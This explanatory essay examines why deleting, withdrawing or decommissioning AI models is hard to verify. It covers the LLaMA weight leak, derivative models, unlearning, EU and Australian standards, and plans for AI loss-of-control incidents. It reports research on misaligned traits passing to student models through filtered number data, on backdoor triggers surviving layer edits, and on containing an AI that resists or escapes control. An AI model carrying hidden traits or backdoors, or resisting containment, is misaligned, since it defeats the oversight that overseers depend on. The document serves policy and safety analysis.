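A developer's decision about its own copies matters much less once outsiders have the weights. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass it on to others, so Meta could not have removed the weights by having a central server cleared. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, which take up 130 GB at two bytes each and fit on a USB stick.

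If the FTC had ordered Meta to delete LLaMA that April on the terms it set for Everalbum, Meta could have complied fully and truthfully sworn that it had. Almost everyone who had downloaded the models could still have kept using them. Terms like Rite Aid's would have helped only a little more, because Meta knew which researchers it had approved but had no list of the people who used the BitTorrent link.

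When a developer releases weights openly, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, it usually has no complete list of recipients. It can stop running the model and stop distributing it, and it can prove fairly easily that it has stopped distributing it, but it can't recall the copies people already have.

### Derivative models

Derivative models can outlast the models they came from even if nothing leaks. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003. OpenAI's shutdown of text-davinci-003 in January 2024 did not affect Alpaca, nor would deleting LLaMA have done so.

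California's legislature tried to account for derivatives in SB 1047, an AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to promptly carry out a "full shutdown," which meant stopping the training and operation of the model and any derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power. A new model trained on the original's outputs is not a copy, so it apparently fell outside the definition.

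The Everalbum order was broader in that it covered models developed even partly with the users' data. A model fine-tuned from one of Everalbum's would clearly count. Lawyers could argue over whether a model trained only on the outputs of an Everalbum model counts, since its developers would have used the photos only indirectly.

A 2025 experiment suggests that a model's outputs deserve attention when the model is deleted. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers, then fine-tuned a "student", which began as the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the examples. The student named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without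 the instruction showed no such change.

The same thing happened with a more worrying trait, misalignment. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned through training on insecure computer code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its outputs before training the student on them. The student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of ordinary questions, while the original model gave none. The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues explain this with a proof that if the two start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about.

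An operator who destroys a model because of a bad trait should therefore also look for data the model wrote, and for related models trained on that data. Reading the data may not be enough, because the trait doesn't have to be visible in it. But the experiment involved simple traits in student models fine-tuned on data from a single teacher, and it doesn't suggest that somebody could rebuild a deleted model from a list of numbers.

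### Why a model's answers can't prove forgetting

A company that has trained a model on forbidden data may offer to keep the model and remove the data's influence, which is called unlearning. *Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) proves that no test of what the model does can show conclusively whether unlearning has worked.

They argue that for any model that has truly forgotten something, there could be another that gives exactly the same output for every input but whose inner layers still contain everything the old model had learned. A score computed only from outputs would be the same for both. For example, suppose an image classifier has to forget cats. If its developer deletes only the final "cat" answer, the classifier will never identify a cat again, but all the layers that recognise cats are unchanged.

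Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested this on an image classifier with a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it give a wrong answer. They assumed the developer knew only 10% of the poisoned training images that had created the backdoor. Editing one layer cut the trigger's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the trigger was still present in earlier layers and worked again after one to ten steps of further training.

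Retraining on the remaining data is the usual standard for correct deletion, but here it left the trigger working 76% to 100% of the time, presumably because 90% of the poisoned images were still in the data. Even the most thorough method fails if the list of what to delete is incomplete, as it did in the searches for machines and checkpoints.

The paper proposes comparing a model's inner layers with those of models retrained without the deleted data. An auditor would need access to the weights, and retraining a frontier model even once would be extremely expensive. The team also built models from which data can be deleted exactly, and deletion gave the same result as retraining in all 2,400 tests. But the version that guarantees exact deletion from every weight classified only 49% of images correctly on a standard test, so it isn't a realistic replacement for today's models.

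All this concerns data inside a model that stays in use, but it also matters when a developer replaces a withdrawn model with a new one. If an auditor questions the new model and finds none of the old behaviour, that is some evidence of how the new model will behave, but very little evidence of what its weights contain.

### Legal terms and government standards

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes withdrawing an AI system from recalling it, and lets the European Commission ask for either for a problematic general-purpose model. The table compares these terms with the Californian definition and Australia's standard for government agencies, the Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025).

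| Term | What has to happen | Can the weights survive? | Evidence of completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full shutdown (SB 1047, vetoed) | The model and the derivatives under the developer's control stop running | Yes | None specified, though outside auditors would have checked compliance with the bill every year |
| Withdrawal (EU) | Measures aim to keep a system in the supply chain from reaching the market | Yes | None in the definition |
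| Recall (EU) | Measures aim to get the system back from its users, take it out of service or disable it | Yes | None in the definition |
| Decommissioning (Australia) | The agency shuts the system down and wipes or reuses its equipment | Not on wiped equipment | A final report on the process |

Both European definitions cover measures "aiming to" achieve a result, so a measure can count as a recall even if it misses some copies. The terms come from the law on ordinary products. They work better there because a customer who returns a faulty toaster no longer has it, whereas one who returns a model's weights may still have a copy.

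The Australian standard comes closest to requiring evidence. Agencies must finish with a report to the people affected that details the decommissioning process and compliance. The standard doesn't require an independent check of the report or proof that the agency's list of components was complete. Other parts of the standard would help with such a list because they require agencies to track model versions in audit logs. An auditor could compare those logs with the final report, although the decommissioning section doesn't suggest this.

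In its addendum for AI agents, the Digital Transformation Agency tells agencies to remove or repurpose the logs unique to each agent, but in the main standard it tells them to preserve any records related to the system. An agency that deletes an agent's logs first may destroy the best evidence of where the agent left copies or credentials. It would be safer to move the logs to separate storage and delete them only after somebody has checked that the agent is fully removed.

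### Plans for losing control of an AI

Emergency plans for an AI that escapes human control should require the strongest evidence that it has been removed. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments had no common framework for such incidents and that companies had no clear thresholds for declaring an emergency. Their main recommendations concern detecting, escalating and containing incidents. They want containment measures to be fast and flexible, and warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough. None of these recommendations would require proof that the AI is gone before the emergency ends. That is understandable because the report is about starting a response, but someone will eventually have to decide when to end the response.

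Gruetzemacher deals with that decision more directly, since his plan has responders neutralize the threat before they ease any containment. For accidents, he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges. Responders could reset them fairly quickly, and systems would first restart in a "safe mode" for diagnosis. If an AI resists, responders would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was over.

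Gruetzemacher calls verification crucial and very challenging but leaves it largely out of scope, so his plan makes the end of containment depend on evidence it doesn't define. Containment could be extremely disruptive. In the severe cases he considers, it means shutting down networks or even power supplies, and officials would be under great pressure to accept weak evidence and turn them back on.

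OpenAI's quick restart of its evaluations in July 2026 shows that relaxing containment too early is a realistic mistake, even when much less is at stake.
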